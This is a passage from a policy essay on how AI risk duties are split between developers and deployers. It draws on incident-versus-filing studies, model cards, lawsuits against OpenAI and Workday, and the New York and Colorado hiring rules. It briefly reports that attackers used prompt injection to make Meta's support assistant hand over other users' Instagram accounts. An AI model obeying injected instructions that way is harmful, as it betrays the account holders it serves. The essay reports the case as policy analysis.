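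Both criticisms can be correct, because most of the Act's costs come from duties other than those that would help the applicant most. If 1,000 rejected applicants a year asked an employer to have a person reread their résumés, and each review took ten minutes of a recruiter's time at €30 an hour, the employer would pay €5,000 a year. That is no more than the Commission's lowest estimate for human oversight, and some of the applicants would get an interview.

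## Whether developers can foresee and prevent harm that arises in use

The applicant in the hiring example could have lost her chance at an interview through either of two mistakes. The model may mark down career gaps, which its developer could discover by testing, or the cut-off of 70 may be too high for the job, which probably only the employer would notice. People who would leave risk management to developers and people who would divide it disagree largely about which kind of mistake causes more of the harm.

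A developer can prevent a harm only if it can foresee it and do something about it at an acceptable cost:

share of harm developers could prevent = share they could foresee × share of that they could stop

If developers could foresee 90% of all harm and stop 90% of what they foresaw, they could prevent 81% of it, and duties on developers would be nearly enough. If they could stop only 40% of what they foresaw, they could prevent 36%, and others would have to prevent most of the harm. Foreseeing a harm here means expecting that kind of harm, not the particular case. The software firm can't know that this applicant will miss out, but it can expect some customers to leave the cut-off at 70 for jobs it doesn't suit.

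There are no good measurements of how much of the harm that arises in use developers can foresee, or how much they can prevent. The available evidence compares recorded incidents with what companies and developers had written about the risks of AI.

### Incidents and company filings

*Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026, compares AI incidents with what the companies involved had told their investors. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. These companies must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements.

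A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the records of each incident to classify it as one of 24 types of risk. It also identified who suffered the harm and which organisations had provided and deployed the system. It then searched the risk sections of the filings for the same 24 types. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the harm. The researchers checked whether it had named that type of risk each time:

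| When the company named the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The results varied greatly with the kind of harm. Companies named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, in which a system malfunctions, gives false information or is compromised by an attack. They did so for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These percentages include risks that companies named only after the harm occurred, which doesn't show foresight. For risks named beforehand, the figures are 62% and 1%.

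### Who provided and who deployed the systems

The researchers took their definitions of provider and deployer from the EU's AI Act. They counted both people who run scams for money and researchers who test products already on the market as deployers. The coding is less reliable for deployers than for providers. When a smaller model independently coded a tenth of the incidents, its agreement with the larger model was 0.86 to 0.92 on providers and 0.66 to 0.84 on deployers.

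In a case like the hiring example, the main results would leave out the company that made the model, even if the model was at fault. A check that included such suppliers added only 53 incidents and changed the results little, but news reports may seldom mention whose model a product uses.

The paper doesn't report how often one organisation was both provider and deployer, or how many incidents involved a separate deployer. It does report that companies had named the risk beforehand in 58% of cases where they only provided the system, 38% where they provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. If these three groups make up all the matched incidents, the overall rate of 45% means that at most about two-thirds of the incidents involved a company in both roles (66% at a rate of 38% and 34% at a rate of 58% average 45%). By the same reasoning, at most about two-fifths involved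 a company that only deployed the system.

Those limits are too wide to support strong conclusions. They also don't show how many incidents had a separate deployer, because a company that only provided a system may have supplied it to a business, a researcher or someone at home. In three of the seven incidents the paper describes in detail, one company, Meta or Snap, had both roles. In two others the deployers were researchers testing commercial products, and people who propose duties for deployers are rarely thinking of such researchers.

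The researchers also recorded where each harm first arose. Excluding the seven incidents whose type of risk companies named only beforehand, 58% arose in the system's own output or behaviour, 25% in how people used or encountered the system, and 17% in wider systems such as labour markets. This seems to favour developer duties, but the first group includes any wrong output that harmed the person it concerned, such as an unfair score of 64, even if the employer had been warned not to use the tool for that job.

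The matched incidents also underrepresent misuse. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 matched ones, partly because the records often name no organisation as provider or deployer. The sample also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had links to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

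### What filings for investors can show

Financial materiality requires a company to disclose a risk only if it matters to investors. Impact materiality also requires it to disclose risks to other people, even if they never cost the company anything. A rule that requires both is called double materiality. Wrongful rejections harm applicants far more than they harm the software firm, so the firm could reasonably leave them out of a report for investors, but not out of one based on impact.

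Companies use SEC filings to disclose risks that are financially material, and companies as large as Amazon and Apple can treat a single accident as too small to matter to investors. A company that doesn't mention a risk may therefore still have foreseen it. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon named no harm from AI in its annual filing before the accident or in the next one. Amazon had named the relevant type of risk beforehand for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72.

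A company that mentions a risk may not have thought about it much. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) cites an average of 13 pages on risk in recent filings by Fortune 500 companies. *Whose Risks Count?* examines 94 incidents in which the company named the type of risk both before and after the incident. The company had described the harm for the same kind of system or use in 46 of them, only in general terms in 43, and not at all in 5. One of Microsoft's warnings, "AI algorithms may be flawed", is broad enough to cover many different harms.

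The researchers also estimated how many matches chance alone would produce by shuffling the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year and counting again. By chance, companies would have named the risk beforehand for 54% of system failures, not far below the actual 62%. For harms to society, the figure would have been 29%, compared with an actual 1%. The filings are therefore weak evidence that companies foresaw their own technical failures, but good evidence that companies leave harms to society out of their filings.

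The share of harms to society that companies never named falls from 98% to 58% when the risks are sorted into seven broad groups instead of 24 types. The researchers reasonably object that, with the broader groups, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers would count as a warning about damage to public debate.

Companies can also foresee a harm and still fail to prevent it. In January 2026, Meta told investors that its AI agents were exposed to prompt injection and other weaknesses. In April, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to link other people's Instagram accounts to new email addresses, which let them take over the accounts. Meta both built and ran the assistant, so no other company's choices kept it from preventing the takeovers.

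### What developers write about their models

Model cards, the documents that developers publish to describe their models, reflect the developer's own view of risk more closely than filings do. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examined about 461,000 cards on Hugging Face as of July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template text in place. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risks, including many that developers had copied from one another.

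The researchers compared these mentions with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and with 869 incidents recorded up to January 2025. A language model did most of the sorting into seven categories. In a test on risks that people had already sorted, it chose the same category 83% of the time.

| Kind of risk | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
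| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The first row combines two categories, and its figure for researchers is what remains after subtracting the other rows from the total. Developers wrote mainly about these two categories, which account for about half of the recorded incidents. This supports the view that developers can foresee a large part of the harm. The gap is largest for malicious use, which accounts for 22% of incidents but only 4% of developers' mentions. Most of those incidents involved fraud or the manipulation of particular people.

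The paper suggests that developers overlook such risks because these risks depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The percentages can't establish this, since they measure how often developers mention a risk. A developer who mentions fraud once has foreseen it, even if the same list includes many technical faults. Malicious use's share of the catalog also roughly quadrupled from 2022 to 2024, so developers seem to learn from what happens. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, and developers of closed models may know more about how people misuse them.

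Preventing harm is probably harder than foreseeing it. One risk in the catalog, for a model that makes videos, is "outputs realistic faces". A fraudster and a film-maker might both want realistic faces, and the developer can't easily tell them apart. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests for such a video comes from a fraudster, and a filter blocks 90% of fraudulent requests but also 2% of honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 fraudulent ones and 19,980 honest ones. A stricter filter would stop more fraud but make the product less useful to nearly everyone who pays for it.

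Developers sometimes foresee a harm and leave others to prevent it. Some warn in their model cards that a model "should not be solely relied upon for real-time critical medical decisions". The developer of a downloadable model can do little more than give this warning, but a hospital using the model can have a doctor check its output.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

When someone uses ChatGPT at home, no separate deployer shares the work of managing risk, because OpenAI both makes the model and runs the service. Several US states have sued the company over harm they say resulted from using ChatGPT, but their allegations remain unproven.

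Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the state says that the defendants design, develop, test, operate and distribute ChatGPT. It alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicide and helped people plan violence, that OpenAI neither tested it adequately nor warned of its dangers, and that the resulting harm was foreseeable.

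Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. The states allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions, and they cite whistleblowers as evidence that the company should have known. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they do not reflect eight independent investigations. California sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

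OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its protections for young users, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. "While no system can be perfect, we'll continue to work with experts," it said, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. All the alleged harm may predate that version, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of its protections don't work as intended.

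In three private suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that a chatbot is not liable when someone makes criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Because there is no separate deployer, the dispute is now about the user's responsibility, and dividing duties between developers and deployers does not settle it.

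In these cases, it is more useful to ask what OpenAI knew and could have changed. OpenAI can learn from conversations on its own service, whereas the software firm in the hiring example may never see whom its customers reject. Once users have reported the same kind of harm several times, a company in OpenAI's position can hardly call the next case unforeseeable. OpenAI can also change both the model and the service. In September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. At an ordinary employer or school, the deployer would decide who may use a chatbot.

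### Which harms each party can prevent

Developers can mostly control technical failures, security weaknesses and toxic output. They readily write about these risks and can often correct them. The driverless-car company Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. However, both companies acted after something had gone wrong and under outside pressure, so developers may not prevent a harm unprompted even when they can. The Delphi experts' high ratings of developers' responsibility fit this group of harms best.

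Developers can partly foresee and prevent discrimination. Bias features prominently in model cards, so the software firm could hardly claim that it did not foresee a penalty for career gaps. But the number of qualified people who miss out also depends on each employer's cut-off score and applicants.

Deployers are better placed to prevent harm from using a system for an unsuitable task, trusting it too much or failing to check its output, because they control how it is used. This argument is strong, but the incident data are limited. Overreliance and loss of human control account for only 2% of the incidents in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, but incident databases depend heavily on news coverage. News coverage misses harm that nobody notices, such as a wrongful rejection that neither the employer nor the applicant recognises. The shortage of research on systems in use makes the true share even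 harder to estimate.

No single company can prevent most AI fraud. A developer can make it harder to imitate a real person, but a criminal can switch to a downloaded model, and the victim may see the result on another company's platform. The same is true of much disinformation and of the gradual decline of trustworthy sources, to which many companies and users contribute.

A very large company can be responsible for a kind of harm to society that would usually take many companies to cause. In November 2024, Google's changes to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, according to *Whose Risks Count?*. Google could have prevented that alone. In the matched data, about two-fifths of harms to society first arose in a system's own behaviour or in the way people used it, where one company may have considerable control.

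### Data that could settle the rest

Some of the missing figures could come from existing data. The public dataset from *Whose Risks Count?* identifies the provider, the deployer and the supplier of the faulty component wherever the records allow. It also records whether the harm came from normal use or misuse, and whether a person could have intervened. Anyone could use it to count the incidents that had a separate deployer and see how many of those involved normal use. These counts would still leave out harm that no journalist reported.

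A more direct test would compare many deployers using the same model. Suppose 50 employers use one hiring tool, and each rereads a random sample of the applications it rejected before and after the developer releases a new version of the model. If wrongful rejections fall from 2% to 0.5% at nearly every employer, most of the harm came from the model. If the average barely changes but the rate ranges from 0.2% to 8% between employers, most of the harm depends on how they use the tool. Employers would have to share records that could be used against them in court, so a regulator might have to require them to take part.

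Developers' foresight is harder to study from outside the company. The best evidence would come from comparing the risk assessments developers wrote before release with the incidents that followed. The state lawsuits could make some of OpenAI's internal documents public.

Better incident reports would also help. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that companies report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which US companies use to tell investors about important events between regular reports. These filings would be faster and more specific than annual lists of risks, but would cover only incidents that matter to investors. Reports of serious incidents under the EU's AI Act should cover more of the harm to other people, but they go to regulators rather than the public. Regulators could publish yearly totals, without naming companies, that show how often incidents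 were caused by the model, by the product built on it or by the way the deployer used that product.

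## Whether divided duties leave anyone answerable

Better data on where harm arises would help regulators, but an applicant rejected because of a faulty hiring tool needs someone to answer for that decision by explaining what happened and, if at fault, putting it right. If she complains, the employer can blame the score, the software firm can blame the employer's cut-off, and the model company can say it never sold a hiring tool, and all three may be telling the truth.

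In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He proposed judging each official separately, by what that person contributed and whether he or she had an excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that can punish people for things they didn't control. He also rejected blaming the whole organisation, because that lets off the individuals who did most of the harm.

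Companies in an AI supply chain can easily excuse themselves by pleading both ignorance and lack of choice. An employer, for example, may not know that its hiring tool marks down career gaps, and may have had to accept the supplier's terms to get the tool.

Sometimes each party can show that its own fault made no difference to the outcome. Suppose the applicant's résumé deserved a 72. The software firm's file converter dropped her headings, which lowered her score by 4 points, and the model took off another 4 for a career gap, leaving 64. If only one company had corrected its fault, she would have scored 68 and still missed the cut-off of 70. Courts have long made exceptions to the usual test of causation for cases like this, but she would have to know about both faults to rely on such an exception.

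### How supply chains hide who did what

In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extend the problem from single organisations to chains of them. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. An employer knows the firm that supplies its software but may not know whose model that firm uses, let alone who supplied the training data.

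Reed and colleagues draw on this work to argue that making one party responsible for the whole chain is incoherent when several contributed to the outcome. They also cite the view that it makes sense to hold a party to account only if it has both knowledge and control at the same time. In the hiring example, no company has both for the whole chain.

A contract can leave one party paying for another's fault. Software suppliers commonly limit what they owe a customer to one year's fees. If an employer pays $12,000 a year for a hiring tool and 20 rejected applicants each win $3,000 from the employer in court, the employer owes $60,000 but can recover only $12,000 from the software firm under such a limit, even if the fault was entirely in the software. The limit doesn't bind the applicants, who never signed the contract, but they would need a legal basis for suing the software firm directly.

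Trade secrecy can prevent even the deployer from explaining a decision. Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from a private company, which kept its method secret. Neither the district nor the teachers who risked losing their jobs over a score could check it. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district later settled. The teachers could bring that claim because their employer was a public body with constitutional duties, so someone turned down by a private company would need a different argument.

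Other information disappears without anyone hiding it. If the model company withdraws a version of its model in March and the applicant complains in June, it may be impossible to score her résumé again under the same conditions.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco, is the leading US test of whether the vendor of a hiring tool can be liable for discrimination along with the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, but none of the employers, in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

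The main federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin (2024) held that a company can be such an agent when employers delegate one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if software does the rejecting. She therefore rejected Workday's argument that discrimination law binds employers and that Workday merely sells software.

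Lin's reasoning addresses a problem close to Thompson's. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. The lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor weren't covered either, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". She also cited an earlier case in which a pension administrator was liable for using tables that led to lower benefits for women. Under Workday's argument, that administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

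Lin rejected other parts of the case, finding that Workday was not an employment agency, because it doesn't find workers for employers, and that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that it intended to discriminate. His remaining claims concern disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group.

Under the agency theory, applicants can pursue the vendor as well as the employer. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that employers remain responsible under federal law for tools that vendors supply. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers in Connecticut have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October.

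A ruling on 22 June 2026 strengthened the theory under California law. Lin held that an agent answers directly for its own part in the decision, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were, so applicants don't have to prove a case against each employer first. She also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. Sellers includes gaps in employment history among those signs, so penalizing career gaps could turn out to be disability discrimination.

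However, according to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the theory covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. In the hiring example, the software firm might answer for the model's treatment of career gaps and the employer for the cut-off. But the employer kept the firm's recommended cut-off of 70, and it is not obvious whose choice that was.

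Getting evidence has been harder than finding a legal theory. The plaintiffs asked for Workday's own bias tests and for its customers' data on applicants. A magistrate judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The tests were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday also had no legal right to obtain its customers' data on demand. Yet some of the outside organisations subpoenaed for applicant data had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to work it out. She did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

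Maatman and colleagues, whose law firm advises employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias testing to keep the results confidential. This is sensible advice for a client, but if every company followed it, the people the tools reject would rarely see the best evidence of whether those tools are biased.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse a class action for applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability, and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people, and that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data the plaintiffs had obtained didn't include it. The plaintiffs' accounts involve 112 employers that had switched on one of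 the disputed features and nearly 500 that hadn't.

Workday may be right that many of the 15,000 never went through its AI. But applicants can't tell which features an employer has switched on, which protects the companies that do know. The plaintiffs' lawyers may share the blame for gaps in their evidence. In January, Lin said there were signs that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

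The certification of the age claim in May 2025 was only preliminary. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin found enough of a common policy in the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", even though the tools might work differently for different employers. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal mid-case against her decision that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. She will hear the arguments about both groups on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

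In a second lawsuit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants argue that AI scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The Act generally lets applicants see a report before an employer rejects them because of it, and dispute any errors. If the argument succeeds, an applicant could challenge a wrong score without proving discrimination.

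### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City tried to avoid the problem of divided duties by giving the main duty to employers. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer can't use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law places no duty on the software's vendor, although many employers depend on the vendor to arrange the audit.

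For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as an applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because many may not have been covered. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. The law doesn't cover an employer whose recruiters give equal weight to the score and an interview.

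The law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, because coverage depends on how recruiters use the score, which outsiders can't see, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't have to tell anyone or explain why. A missing audit could therefore mean either an exemption or a violation, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the city wrote the rules, civil society groups complained that business lobbying had narrowed them. The employer in the hiring example would be covered if it were in New York, because it rejected everyone who scored below 70 without reading their résumés. It could probably avoid coverage by having a recruiter give each résumé as much weight as the score.

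This freedom may also have affected which audits became public. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US regulators have traditionally treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the posted audits were above it. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to it. Sellers cites Stanford research showing that even a tool that passes an audit in aggregate can systematically screen out Black applicants.

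The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had mostly waited for complaints, and it received two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with a hiring tool, staff misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

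The comptroller's findings are stronger evidence of weak enforcement than the students' count, because the department and the auditors looked at the same companies. The findings are also good evidence against relying on complaints, since an applicant who never received a notice has little reason to suspect that an employer owed her one.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Developers had to give deployers documentation, and deployers had to manage risk and assess each system every year. People could ask for a human to review a decision that went against them, where this was technically feasible.

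Governor Jared Polis published his reservations when he signed the law and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Technology companies, start-ups and investors objected to its costs. At a special session in August 2025, legislators considered a replacement that would have made developers and deployers jointly liable. Technology companies opposed this and the talks failed, so legislators only postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

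Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the act in April 2026. On 14 May, before it had ever applied, a new law repealed and replaced it, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news report, describes how it divides the work:

| | What the new law provides |
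|---|---|
| Developers | Tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations, the kinds of training data and how to use the system properly |
| Deployers | Keep records, tell people before using the system on them, and explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days |
| Affected people | Can correct wrong data and ask for a "meaningful human review" |
| Liability for discrimination | Developer and deployer each pay in proportion to their fault, and the developer pays only if the deployer used the system as intended |
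| Enforcement | Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties |

The duty of care and the yearly assessments from 2024 don't appear in 葉's account. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its outcomes. The applicant may not lose much, because she can still ask for a human review. An employer's yearly assessment of its tool might never have helped her, but a recruiter who had to reread her résumé might notice her six years of experience. Bank customers will also benefit. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), a bank will have to show them all the data its AI used to refuse a loan.

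But these rights depend on whether the AI "materially influenced" the decision, which could become a loophole like the one in New York. In August the attorney general's office asked for views on both a low and a high threshold. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants a narrower test than the one in the October draft rules and at least a year to comply after the final version (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). Its complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules will come out shortly before they apply.

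It is unclear when the law will be enforced. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the xAI lawsuit has suspended enforcement, but later that month the Chamber was still preparing for 1 January. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Until 2030, companies will get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, unless it was deliberate or repeated. An employer that forgot to tell the applicant about its tool could, long after someone else had taken the job, avoid a penalty by starting to send notices.

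### Ways to keep the blame from disappearing

Naming one party for each task, as the cloud industry's framework does, gives that party a clear reason to do the task if someone checks, but nobody has a reason to look for faults between tasks. In the example with the two 4-point errors, the software firm and the model company could each work to a reasonable standard and the applicant would still lose her interview. New York also named a single party, but that party could excuse itself.

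Under joint liability, a victim can collect the full amount from any party that shares responsibility for the harm. The party that pays can then recover the others' shares from them. The rule makes the most difference when one of the parties can't pay. Suppose a large employer and its software firm unlawfully reject 200 applicants, who lose $3,000 each, or $600,000 in total. A court finds the software firm 60% at fault and the employer 40%, but the firm has only $60,000.

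| Rule | Software firm pays | Employer pays | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share, as in Colorado | $60,000 | $240,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint liability with a right to recover | $60,000 | $540,000 | $600,000 |

Joint liability gives the employer a strong reason to choose a careful and well-insured supplier and to ask for its test results. Applicants also do not have to work out who did what, since the companies have the records and can argue about shares between themselves. But a party with little fault and a lot of money may pay for nearly everything. Large developers could respond by refusing to supply small firms. They could also cap their liability by contract, as with the $12,000 limit, so a right to recover is worth much less to a customer that had to sign it away.

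Some consumer law already works roughly like this. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) find in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* that India's product liability rules could cover everyone from the supplier of training data to the company that uses the finished system. They cite a US doctrine that holds liable every party that helped bring a product to the consumer. But they warn that India's law has no good way to divide liability proportionately when the parties' roles overlap. The law also excludes free services and purely economic losses, so it would probably do little for a job applicant.

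A presumption against whoever holds the evidence deals more directly with the problem in *Mobley*. If a company refuses to hand over relevant records, the court assumes that they would have supported the claim. Workday would have had to choose between disclosing its bias tests and letting the court presume that the tools had a disparate impact. The rule would give companies a reason to test and keep records. But it has to apply to the party that controls the evidence, because it would be unfair to presume against Workday over applicant data that only its customers can release.

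The European Commission proposed such a presumption in 2022, in an AI Liability Directive that would have covered people who suffered discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. It announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive combines joint liability with rules on evidence. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. If defective software in an insulin pump gave a patient the wrong dose, she could claim the full amount from either the pump's maker or the company that made the software. If she has a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect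 if the defendant refuses. A court can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

This should make manufacturers more careful about the components they buy. It has much less effect on deployers, who are generally liable only if they substantially modify a product. The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The applicant could not use it, because discrimination and lost income from a job she never got don't count by themselves.

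### Who enforces the duties

All these remedies depend on someone bringing a case. In New York, an employer that fails to post a required audit can face a penalty of up to $1,500 a day, or almost $550,000 over a year. If the chance of getting caught is 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is about $550, and an employer that cared only about money would not pay $10,000 for an audit. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected penalty is about $11,000, and the same employer would buy the audit. The city could therefore change employers' behaviour by catching more violators, without raising the fine.

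Private lawsuits can replace some of this enforcement, and may have to. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had earlier supported Mobley's case, but according to Mills, a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing disparate-impact claims contradicts the main US law on employment discrimination. Few applicants could afford to sue over one lost interview, though, and *Mobley* might not have got this far without the prospect of a very large group of plaintiffs. If Lin breaks up the age group in March, most of its 15,000 members will probably not sue alone.

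A duty takes little work to enforce when anyone can see whether it has been met. An inspector who checked ten employers' websites a day could cover 2,200 in a working year, more than five times as many as the students did. But the inspector could not tell from a website whether an employer that had posted nothing was exempt, because that depends on how much weight its recruiters give to the score. Colorado's attorney general might be able to tell by asking for the records that the state requires.

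## What a shared governance structure would require

An attorney general who can demand an employer's records still needs a reason to ask for them. If developers, deployers and affected people shared the work of managing risk, someone would already be looking for harmful patterns and would have to report them. Such a structure needs at least seven parts:

| Requirement | In the hiring example | What can happen without it |
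|---|---|---|
| A named party for every task | The software firm compares pass rates every month | Each company assumes that another one is checking |
| Information passing down and up the chain | The model company shares its test results and known limits, and employers share whom they rejected | Nobody connects a fault in the model with its effects |
| Power to pause the system | The software firm, an employer or the regulator can stop automatic rejections | The tool keeps rejecting people after everyone knows about the fault |
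| A route for complaints | The applicant gets an answer by a fixed date from someone who can change the result | Harm that the companies don't measure stays hidden |
| Money and expertise for representatives | An applicants' association can hire a statistician | The companies win every technical argument |
| An arbiter with legal authority | A regulator can order disclosure and settle disputes | A company that dislikes a decision ignores it |
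| A rule for organisations with two roles | An employer that builds its own tool doesn't judge complaints about it | An organisation approves its own work or votes twice |

### Tasks and information

CoSAI warns that when an incident involves several parts of a system, the response stalls while the teams blame each other. One party should therefore test the whole process, from résumé to rejection, for faults like the two 4-point errors that kept the applicant from getting an interview. The software firm is the obvious choice, since it puts the parts together and serves every employer. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends mapping responsibilities across the whole value chain and providing a means of redress for AI systems that serve the public.

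The software firm can't run that test without information from the others. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration proposed that developers tell deployers what a system is for, and that deployers report back on any changes they made and on the system's actual effects. For a hiring tool, the model company would also have to give notice before it replaced a version of its model. Employers would have to collect applicants' ages, because nobody can test for age bias without that data, and keep it from recruiters.

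Regulators could make employers less afraid of reporting what they find by adapting a rule from American aviation. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach of the rules to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Employers that reported a suspicious pattern promptly could get similar protection from fines, as long as applicants kept any right to compensation.

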